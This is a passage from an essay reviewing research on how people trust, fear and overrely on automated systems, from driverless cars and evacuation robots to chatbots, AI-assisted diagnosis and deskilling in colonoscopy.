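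The comparison also excludes motorways, and none of these cities gets much snow. A good average doesn't rule out bad mistakes either, even in things most parents would expect of any competent driver, such as stopping for a school bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator opened a query in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school bus safety rules.

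With those limits, the evidence strongly favours driverless cars over human drivers on the city streets where they operate. But in YouGov's May 2026 survey, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and only 7% thought a driverless car was.

### Losing control

People may fear driverless cars because they would rather be in control. McKenna (1993), in *It Won't Happen to Me*, asked people to compare their own risk of an accident with the average person's. They thought their risk was below average when they imagined driving, but not when they imagined being passengers. McKenna concluded that their optimism came from feeling in control, because a general belief in their own good luck would have applied when they were passengers too.

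People riding in a driverless car don't control it. Giving them back even a little control might help them trust it. When Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, people were about as willing to use the algorithm when they could make only small adjustments as when they could make larger ones.

The Heartbeat survey suggests that riding in a self-driving car makes people more comfortable travelling without manual control, but no less likely to want it. About three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take over if something goes wrong, and people who have ridden in one are just as likely to want this as people who have not. Yet most riders are comfortable in a car they can't take over. It may not be wise to give passengers control, because a frightened passenger who grabs the wheel could cause a crash.

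### Blaming someone

When a human driver kills someone, there is a person to question and perhaps punish. In YouGov's survey, 40% of Americans named confusion over liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, fewer than named technical malfunctions (59%) or difficulty with unexpected situations (53%). A Texas poll reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll* found support for self-driving vehicles along with a wish for more accountability from the companies.

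People don't always assign blame for these crashes sensibly. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 5,090 participants read about crashes that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of the car that was not at fault more liable if the car was driverless than if a person had been driving it. The driverless car drew their attention, and they imagined what it might have done to avoid the collision.

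When driverless cars crash, it is typically because another vehicle hits them. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were hit. For human drivers, the two were equally common. Much of the bad publicity about driverless cars may therefore come from crashes that another driver caused.

People can also blame a machine less when a human shares the fault. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, told participants about fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The legal outcome of the Uber death in Arizona was similar. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. *Criminal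 Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

If De Freitas and colleagues are right about what causes the extra blame, it should fade as driverless cars become common and attract less attention. Uncertainty about who pays and who is held responsible when someone dies will remain until courts and legislatures settle it.

### Demanding that machines be safer than people

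Many people would not accept a self-driving car that was only as safe as a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present traffic risk.

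By IIHS's figures, Waymo's cars already have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, which would meet the four-to-five standard. By Waymo's own figures, they have about a twentieth as many crashes with serious injuries. Fear of the cars has not fallen sharply, as it should have if people were only waiting for that level of safety. But most Americans still believe the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, so their present reluctance is weak evidence of how they would treat a machine they knew to be safer.

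A popular explanation, which Slotkin (2026) gives in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, is the illusion that everyone is an above-average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested this and other explanations with 4,566 participants in *How safe is safe enough?*. They found that this illusion and a general aversion to algorithms both raised the level of safety people demanded, and that both were hard to overcome.

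But overconfidence can't explain most of the gap in the United States today. In YouGov's survey, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, and 65% thought the same of a car driven by an average driver. Most of these people are underrating the machine, whatever they think of their own skill. Some may also be better drivers than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has not been able to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

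The Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes the association's head, who complains that society expects machines to be flawless while accepting deaths caused by human drivers. There is a good case against waiting for perfection, because if a machine is even slightly safer than people, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths.

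There are also reasons to hold a machine to a higher safety standard than a person. A fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once, while a bad driver endangers only the people nearby. Pedestrians are exposed to the risk without having chosen to ride, and a company profits from exposing them. These reasons justify some extra margin of safety, though it is hard to see how they could justify a factor of a hundred.

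### Lifts and airliners

People have learned to trust an unattended machine with their lives before, and few now worry about riding in a lift without an operator. In NPR's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015), Steve Henn recounts that lifts could run without an operator by about 1900, but passengers who found nobody at the controls would walk out. Operators kept their jobs for another half-century. A strike by New York's lift operators in 1945 brought much of the city to a halt, and building owners began to want automatic lifts. Manufacturers reassured passengers with recorded voices, emergency telephones and a large red stop button.

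Lift passengers kept a means of intervening but rarely used it, which fits what riders say about driverless cars. The history of lifts also suggests that familiarity may take decades to increase trust much, and that people may also need some other reason to adopt the machine. But lifts move in enclosed shafts, so they don't have to deal with unpredictable cyclists.

Airliners are a less encouraging comparison. Autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for generations, and passengers accept this with two pilots in the cockpit. Despite that long experience, when the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to fly in a plane without a pilot, and only 17% said they were likely to.

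The AAA Foundation's results fit both histories. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and driverless private cars. Trains, like lifts, follow a fixed path and meet few surprises. Fear of driverless cars will probably fade where people see them every day for years with few problems, but one memorable crash could revive it, as has happened at least twice already.

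### Following a robot through smoke

Experiments that put people in apparent danger have found that they trust machines too much, the opposite of what the evidence so far suggests. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room, one at a time. The robot went straight there for half of them, but for the others it made the obvious mistake of going into the wrong room first. While each volunteer was reading an article, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off.

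Each volunteer left the room and found the robot pointing towards an exit they had not seen before. The door they had come in through was nearby, with a lit exit sign over it. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the half who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, with a handful of participants in each variation. In one, people still followed the robot after it had spun in circles and the experimenter had announced that it was broken. In another, it pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two of six participants went in that direction, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come. These groups are too small for a percentage to mean much, but more people should have stopped relying on the robot.

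In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, which used a simulated building on a computer screen, people were less likely to follow the robot after it made a mistake. The smoke and noise in the later experiment seem to have removed that effect. Robinette and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the robot as an authority because its sign described it as an emergency guide, and may also have assumed that a university would not put a robot that didn't work in its corridor.

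### Advice on whom to kill

Most people object to letting machines decide whom to kill. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21% supported them. About two-thirds of the opponents thought that such weapons crossed a moral line, and about half worried that nobody would be accountable for them. Everett and colleagues likewise describe low moral trust in these weapons. But opposition depends on circumstances. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were developing them too.

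Keeping a person in charge of each strike is the usual answer to these worries. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well that works. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it was. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile.

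The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. They had also shown participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of drone strikes, and urged them to treat the decisions as real. Even so, when the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment, held in a laboratory, and about 67% in the second, held online with more than 400 participants. They were right about 70% of the time before hearing from the robot and about half the time afterward. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a less humanlike one.

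It makes sense to defer to an adviser who is more likely to be right than you are, but the researchers had given participants no evidence that the robot was. Some participants presumably thought that a machine would remember the symbols better than they did, which is a fair assumption about most machines. Because they never learned whether their answers were correct, they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing, and most of them abandoned an answer that was probably right.

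The most serious objection to both sets of experiments is that participants knew, or could guess, that they were safe. Volunteers in a university building may suspect that smoke is part of the study, and nobody playing a drone operator thinks a real family is about to die. With nothing at stake, agreeing with the robot is the easiest way to get through the session. Holbrook and colleagues' participants reported taking the task seriously, but this is weak evidence because people tend to say that to researchers.

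Real danger might make people more careful, or it might make them more frightened and less sure of themselves, so that they defer to the machine more. No ethics committee would approve the experiment that could settle this, so the best evidence from real danger is the record of accidents. The crew of the Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system even though they had every reason to care where their ship was. That was automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it is usually right. Robinette and colleagues' result is more surprising, because half of their participants had just seen the machine go wrong.

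### Patients and AI diagnosis

Patients welcome AI more than passengers do, provided a doctor stays in charge. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Most (58%) viewed AI in healthcare favourably, but 73% wanted doctors to lead the decisions, and 70% wanted AI that could explain itself, even if it was less accurate.

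A patient who insists on a slightly less accurate diagnosis from a doctor accepts a higher risk of a missed tumour in return for a person who can discuss the diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The doctor may also catch the machine's mistakes, but not all doctors will, and clinicians can lose skill when a machine does the looking for them.

Some people remain suspicious of AI even when a doctor is involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors that differed only in whether they mentioned AI. People rated doctors less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if they used AI, even if only for administration. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that 66% of American adults had little trust in their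 health system to use AI responsibly.

People who want a doctor in charge in principle may still act on a chatbot's wrong answer when it is in front of them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate. Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were just as inclined to follow them.

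### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, people depend on AI without using it themselves. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model is on average as accurate three days ahead as older models were two days ahead. The extra day helps people who have to make large preparations, such as evacuating a hospital.

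The model can also beat the forecasters who use it. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that it had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. People still write those forecasts and issue the warnings. A family deciding whether to leave the coast hears from the center and local officials, and may not know that AI contributed to the forecast.

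This arrangement avoids most of the reluctance that driverless cars provoke, because the public can trust a familiar institution. But the forecasters will often make the forecast worse if they overrule the model whenever they disagree with it, and if they never overrule it, their presence reassures the public without making anyone safer. They do have an advantage over a passenger in a driverless car, because after each season the center can check its forecasts and the model's against what the storms did.

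### Why people can be both reluctant and too trusting

Survey respondents judge a whole class of machines while they are calm and have a familiar alternative. They can say no to driverless cars without consequence, drive home as usual and never find out whether the refusal was wise. People in the smoke-filled corridor faced one particular robot giving a definite instruction, and anyone who ignored it had to choose another way out under pressure. The drone operators were in a similar position, with a fading memory of an image and a robot that sounded sure.

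In both cases, people may be doing what seems easiest to defend at the time. Before boarding, they stay with the human driver they know, and in an emergency they accept help from a machine that somebody apparently put there to provide it. This explanation would fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, but it is a conjecture. These studies tested different people with different machines, and nobody has yet shown that the people most afraid of driverless cars would also follow a faulty robot through smoke.

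If the conjecture is right, public fear offers little protection against bad machines. Fear can keep a machine off the streets or out of hospitals, but the crash record suggests it may keep out good machines too. Once a machine is in use and giving instructions, even people who voted against it may do what it tells them. Their safety then depends on whether someone tested it properly beforehand, because they are unlikely to test it themselves during a fire.

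## Do people keep thinking for themselves when the machine is usually right?

Most people who deal with automated machines aren't in an emergency and usually have time to check what the machine is doing, like a pilot watching an autopilot or a student reading a chatbot's answer. They often fail to check anyway, and researchers in aviation and industrial control rooms were studying why long before chatbots existed.

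### Why checking lapses

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is the lapse in checking seen on the Royal Majesty. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. It can lead a pilot to miss an engine fault because no warning light came on (an error of omission), or to shut down a healthy engine because a warning light did come on (an error of commission).

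Professionals make the same mistakes with language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had invented. The researchers also sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents from the past decade. The number of incidents in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking rose as AI spread, though their share of all incidents held fairly steady.

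People become complacent about automation mainly when they have several things to do at once. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simple flight simulator by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system monitors the engine gauges and corrects the faults it detects. Occasionally the system misses one, and participants are supposed to notice and step in. They do this well when watching the gauges is their only job, but they miss many more of the system's failures when they also have to steer, especially if its reliability has been constant.

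The lapse builds gradually. A new operator checks the machine often and finds nothing wrong. Each check gives her a little more reason to think it works, while the tasks she does by hand go wrong as soon as she neglects them. So she shifts her attention to those tasks, and because the machine rarely fails, nothing bad happens. If it fails once in 1,000 hours and she checks it every minute, she will make about 60,000 checks for every failure she finds. Eventually she may look at the right gauge and not take in what it shows.

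Practice doesn't prevent complacency, because practice with a reliable machine mostly consists of checks that find nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency among experts as well as beginners. Warnings don't help much either, since an operator who knows that a machine sometimes fails still doesn't know when. The volunteer drone operators who deferred to a robot that was only guessing had heard beforehand that it could be wrong. Seeing a machine fail during training helps more. In experiments with a simulated life-support system, people who had seen the diagnostic aid fail checked its later advice more thoroughly than people who had only read a warning, but they still skipped some checks.

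A careful person can still miss a rare failure. A pilot with four things to watch should look least often at the most reliable one, and she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention sensibly. Whether she is checking too little depends on how much good her checks do.

### When a human check helps

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and a person reviews every answer. She catches half of its errors but overrides one correct answer in ten. Assume for now that she replaces every error she catches with the right answer.

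| Machine's accuracy | Correct without her | Errors she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | Correct with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 100 | 80 | 820 |
| 98% | 980 | 10 | 98 | 892 |

Her changes improve the weaker machine's answers slightly and make the better machine's answers much worse. She is equally careful with both, but the better machine leaves her few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil.

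The accuracy at which her help and harm cancel out is easy to find. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that she fixes, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Out of *N* answers, she fixes *N*(1 − *a*)*h* and spoils *Naf*. These are equal when

(1 − *a*)*h* = *af*, which gives *a* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *f*)

With *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the break-even accuracy is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. If the machine is more accurate than that, she should leave its answers unchanged.

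This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. A missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary second scan. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, each error she fixes counts ten times, and the break-even accuracy becomes 10*h* ÷ (10*h* + *f*) = 5 ÷ 5.1, or about 98%. A checker who did more harm than good when all mistakes counted equally is now worth having if the machine errs more than about one time in fifty.

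It is generous to assume that she corrects every error she overrides, because people can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If she finds the right answer only half the time she rejects an error, *h* falls to 0.25 and the break-even accuracy for equally serious mistakes falls to about 71%. Her rates may also change as she gets used to the machine. If complacency makes her override half as many errors and half as many correct answers, the break-even point stays the same, but her overrides do half as much good when the machine's accuracy is below that point and half as much harm when it is above.

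As a machine becomes more accurate, a person checking its answers has to get better at telling right ones from wrong ones to be useful. If missing an error does as much harm as overriding a correct answer, the checker of a machine that is 98% accurate has to be at least 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 99.9% accuracy, she has to be at least 999 times as likely. Few people could do that by reading a more capable system's answers and following their instincts.

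### Cognitive surrender

Unlike an autopilot, which takes over part of a job, a chatbot can take over the reasoning itself. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer without thinking the question through. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone gives a tool one step of the work, such as long division, and keeps control of the rest.

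The participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

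People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to think of its wrong answers anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer wasn't misled by it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Those figures include people who never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

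The same results show why surrender can be worthwhile. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than people who worked alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. If they had treated its answers the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have raised their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Most chatbots do much better than that on puzzles like these, and participants had no reason to suspect this one had been tampered with.

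Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw adds that the experiments demonstrate cognitive surrender cleanly but don't show how people use AI in everyday life. The experiments also measure whether people adopted an answer, which is only indirect evidence of whether they thought about it, since a participant may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

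### Time, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33% on a puzzle they did without the chatbot. It made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice, which they did about three-quarters of the time even without the limit. With or without it, people did much better when the chatbot was right. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people with unlimited time solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, and people with 30 seconds solved 71% and 12%.

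In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, 92% compared with 88%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

With these rates, the break-even formula implies that overriding the chatbot helped the control group only if the chatbot was less than about 62% accurate, assuming again that people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. For the group with money and feedback, the threshold was about 84%. Attentive people can therefore usefully check a considerably more accurate machine than inattentive people can, though present-day models are more than 84% accurate at many tasks.

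Money and feedback didn't undo the damage from wrong advice. The motivated participants solved 64% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot, but only 46% when it was available and wrong. They received the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. Immediate feedback is also rare outside the laboratory. A woman who asks a chatbot about tax on a flat abroad may not learn that its answer was wrong until the tax office writes to her.

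In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. People who enjoy thinking hard consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Saying "I don't know"

People can check the bat-and-ball answer by adding two prices. Many other questions can't be checked this way, and someone who doesn't know the answer does best to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people still admit ignorance when an AI system will answer for them.

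The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong. In three of the experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

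The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
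| AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unprompted. It also made people more confident and less accurate. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI or money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 and their accuracy fell to 10%. People must therefore have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

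People don't usually defer this much. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when they would do better to move further. But the people in that research usually had their own estimate to defend, while people asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle probably have no firm opinion.

The researchers predicted that money would make people more willing to decline questions, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction was wrong. When money made a difference, it raised the share of declined questions by a few percentage points with or without AI, and a large gap remained between the two groups.

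Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. In the experiment with reminders, people with money at stake asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. When the advice appeared automatically, money doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, still only about half that of people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy made them rely less on automated aids.

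The remaining deference cost people money. Based on the averages from the last experiment, someone who saw the AI's answers would lose about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone who didn't. Anyone could have avoided the loss by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong. If its answers had been mostly right, following them would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would have shown only that people had found a good source. Because the questions were chosen this way, the accuracy figures don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so deferring to one of them just as much would probably have raised people's scores.

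The experiments also don't show whether people had good reason to expect correct answers. Participants weren't told the name of the model, and many had presumably used better ones. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear as completely when the AI is usually right, although people would have even less reason to hold back. A wrong guess about a film also has almost no consequences. A doctor who would guess in an online quiz might still refuse to prescribe a drug on the same evidence.

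Even so, better AI might not solve the problem found in the experiments. People who say "I don't know" are more likely to look something up, ask someone else or put off a decision. If a fluent answer removes that hesitation, they will act on the machine's occasional errors as confidently as on its correct answers.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

People who let a chatbot think for them can start thinking for themselves again as soon as it is switched off, unless the ability has faded in the meantime. Losing an ability because a machine now does the work is called deskilling. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations that find at least one is a standard measure of a doctor's skill. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

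Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

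Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This study was observational. Everyone got the AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study. It lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the result. The doctors may also have been busier after the AI arrived, since the study covers 795 examinations from before then and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI.

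It is also unclear how much harm the patients suffered. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, too few to compare. Finding fewer ordinary adenomas still matters because removing them helps prevent cancer, but the study didn't follow patients long enough to see whether more of them became ill.

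Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, rather than counting adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
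|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is about what chance would produce.

The Norwegian results are less reassuring about beginners than about experienced doctors. Beginners improve with practice, and the study was long enough that this improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the beginners also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. Those doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to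 lose skill.

The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had AI to help.

Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may search less thoroughly even when it is off. If so, the Polish result would reflect complacency in doctors who still knew how to find adenomas. That would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but just as bad for a patient examined without AI.

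### Students and writers

Students who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that doctors with decades of practice could lose. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints rather than answers, and some with only their notes and textbooks. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

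Compared with the textbook group, pupils with the standard chatbot did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version did more than twice as well as the textbook group during practice and about as well in the exam. The chatbot's effect on learning therefore depended on whether pupils could use it to avoid the work.

Unlike the Polish study, the experiment has a clear comparison group, but it covered only a few sessions at one school. The exam came soon after the practice, so the results don't show whether pupils would have caught up by the end of the year. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong, and pupils who copied a wrong method may have been worse off than those who copied a right one. A present-day model would make fewer errors but would also be more tempting to copy. Stronger machines can also help people improve, as Go players did by studying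 the moves of AI programs that had beaten them.

The evidence on writing is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT group wrote unaided and the unaided group could use ChatGPT. Weaker connections suggest that people were making less effort, which is the usual reason for using a tool, but don't show that they had become worse writers. It also isn't surprising that people struggle to quote sentences they didn't compose.

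Ibrahim and colleagues also cite randomised experiments on writing as evidence that people who had used a language model went on producing similar ideas and phrases after it was taken away. This suggests a lasting influence, but writing that resembles other people's isn't necessarily worse. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to measure people's writing before they started using AI, let them use it for months, and then compare their unaided writing with that of people who had never had it.

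### If the tool is always there

Many people would struggle with a long division they could do easily at school, but they rarely suffer for it because they carry calculators. Someone might argue that losing the ability to find polyps or structure an argument also does no harm if a machine does it better and is always available, and that it frees time for something else.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept this for some narrow skills, such as mental arithmetic. Calculators are almost perfectly reliable, the skill they replace is limited, and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different, because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement all at once. The models are not yet reliable in all three, and someone who becomes worse at critical thinking will be worse at many tasks that don't involve AI.

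The argument from availability holds up fairly well against ordinary outages. Suppose the Polish result is real, and a clinic's AI works 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would do ten without AI, and on average they would miss adenomas in 0.6 more patients than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors using AI would find adenomas in about 80 more patients in the other 990 examinations. That estimate may be too high if the doctors in the trials had already lost some of their unaided skill through using AI, but even a gain of one percentage point would easily outweigh the loss. A clinic can also postpone most examinations until the system is working again.

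Outages are more dangerous when the work can't wait. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of automated plants take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a job they have had little chance to practise. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They may never have built up the skill, rather than lost it, but either way automation had made it seem unnecessary. Outages that hit every hospital in a country at once would also be much worse than the same number spread over a year, because patients could not go elsewhere.

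The argument is weaker still for skills that people need in order to judge the tool. Suppose the checker in the worked example loses practice and now fixes only 30% of the machine's errors and spoils 20% of its correct answers. Her break-even accuracy falls from 83% to 60%. If the machine's accuracy is between those two figures, she could once have improved its results but now makes them worse, so she would be right to stop overriding it. But if everyone in her position does this, nobody will notice when the machine gets worse, or when someone uses it for cases it handles badly. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which people who depend on AI become less able to tell how far to trust it.

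People can sometimes judge whether a machine has done a job well without being able to do it themselves. Anyone who can add can check the price of the bat and the ball, and forecasters can compare a predicted hurricane track with the real one a few days later. Irlenbusch recommends evaluating people and AI together over time, including what people learn and forget, rather than looking only at average performance. Such evaluation is hardest when mistakes take years to show. A polyp that both the AI and the doctor miss may not be found until it has become a cancer, and by then the doctor may have spent years learning to search only the areas the AI flags.

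## What happens when the machine is also an adviser and a companion?

Doctors eventually find out about a missed cancer, but many of the questions people bring to chatbots never get a definite answer. When someone asks about a tax proposal or a quarrel with her sister, neither she nor researchers can check whether the reply is right. Researchers can instead measure how far a chatbot changes people's minds and how people get on with each other afterwards.

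### Out-arguing the champions

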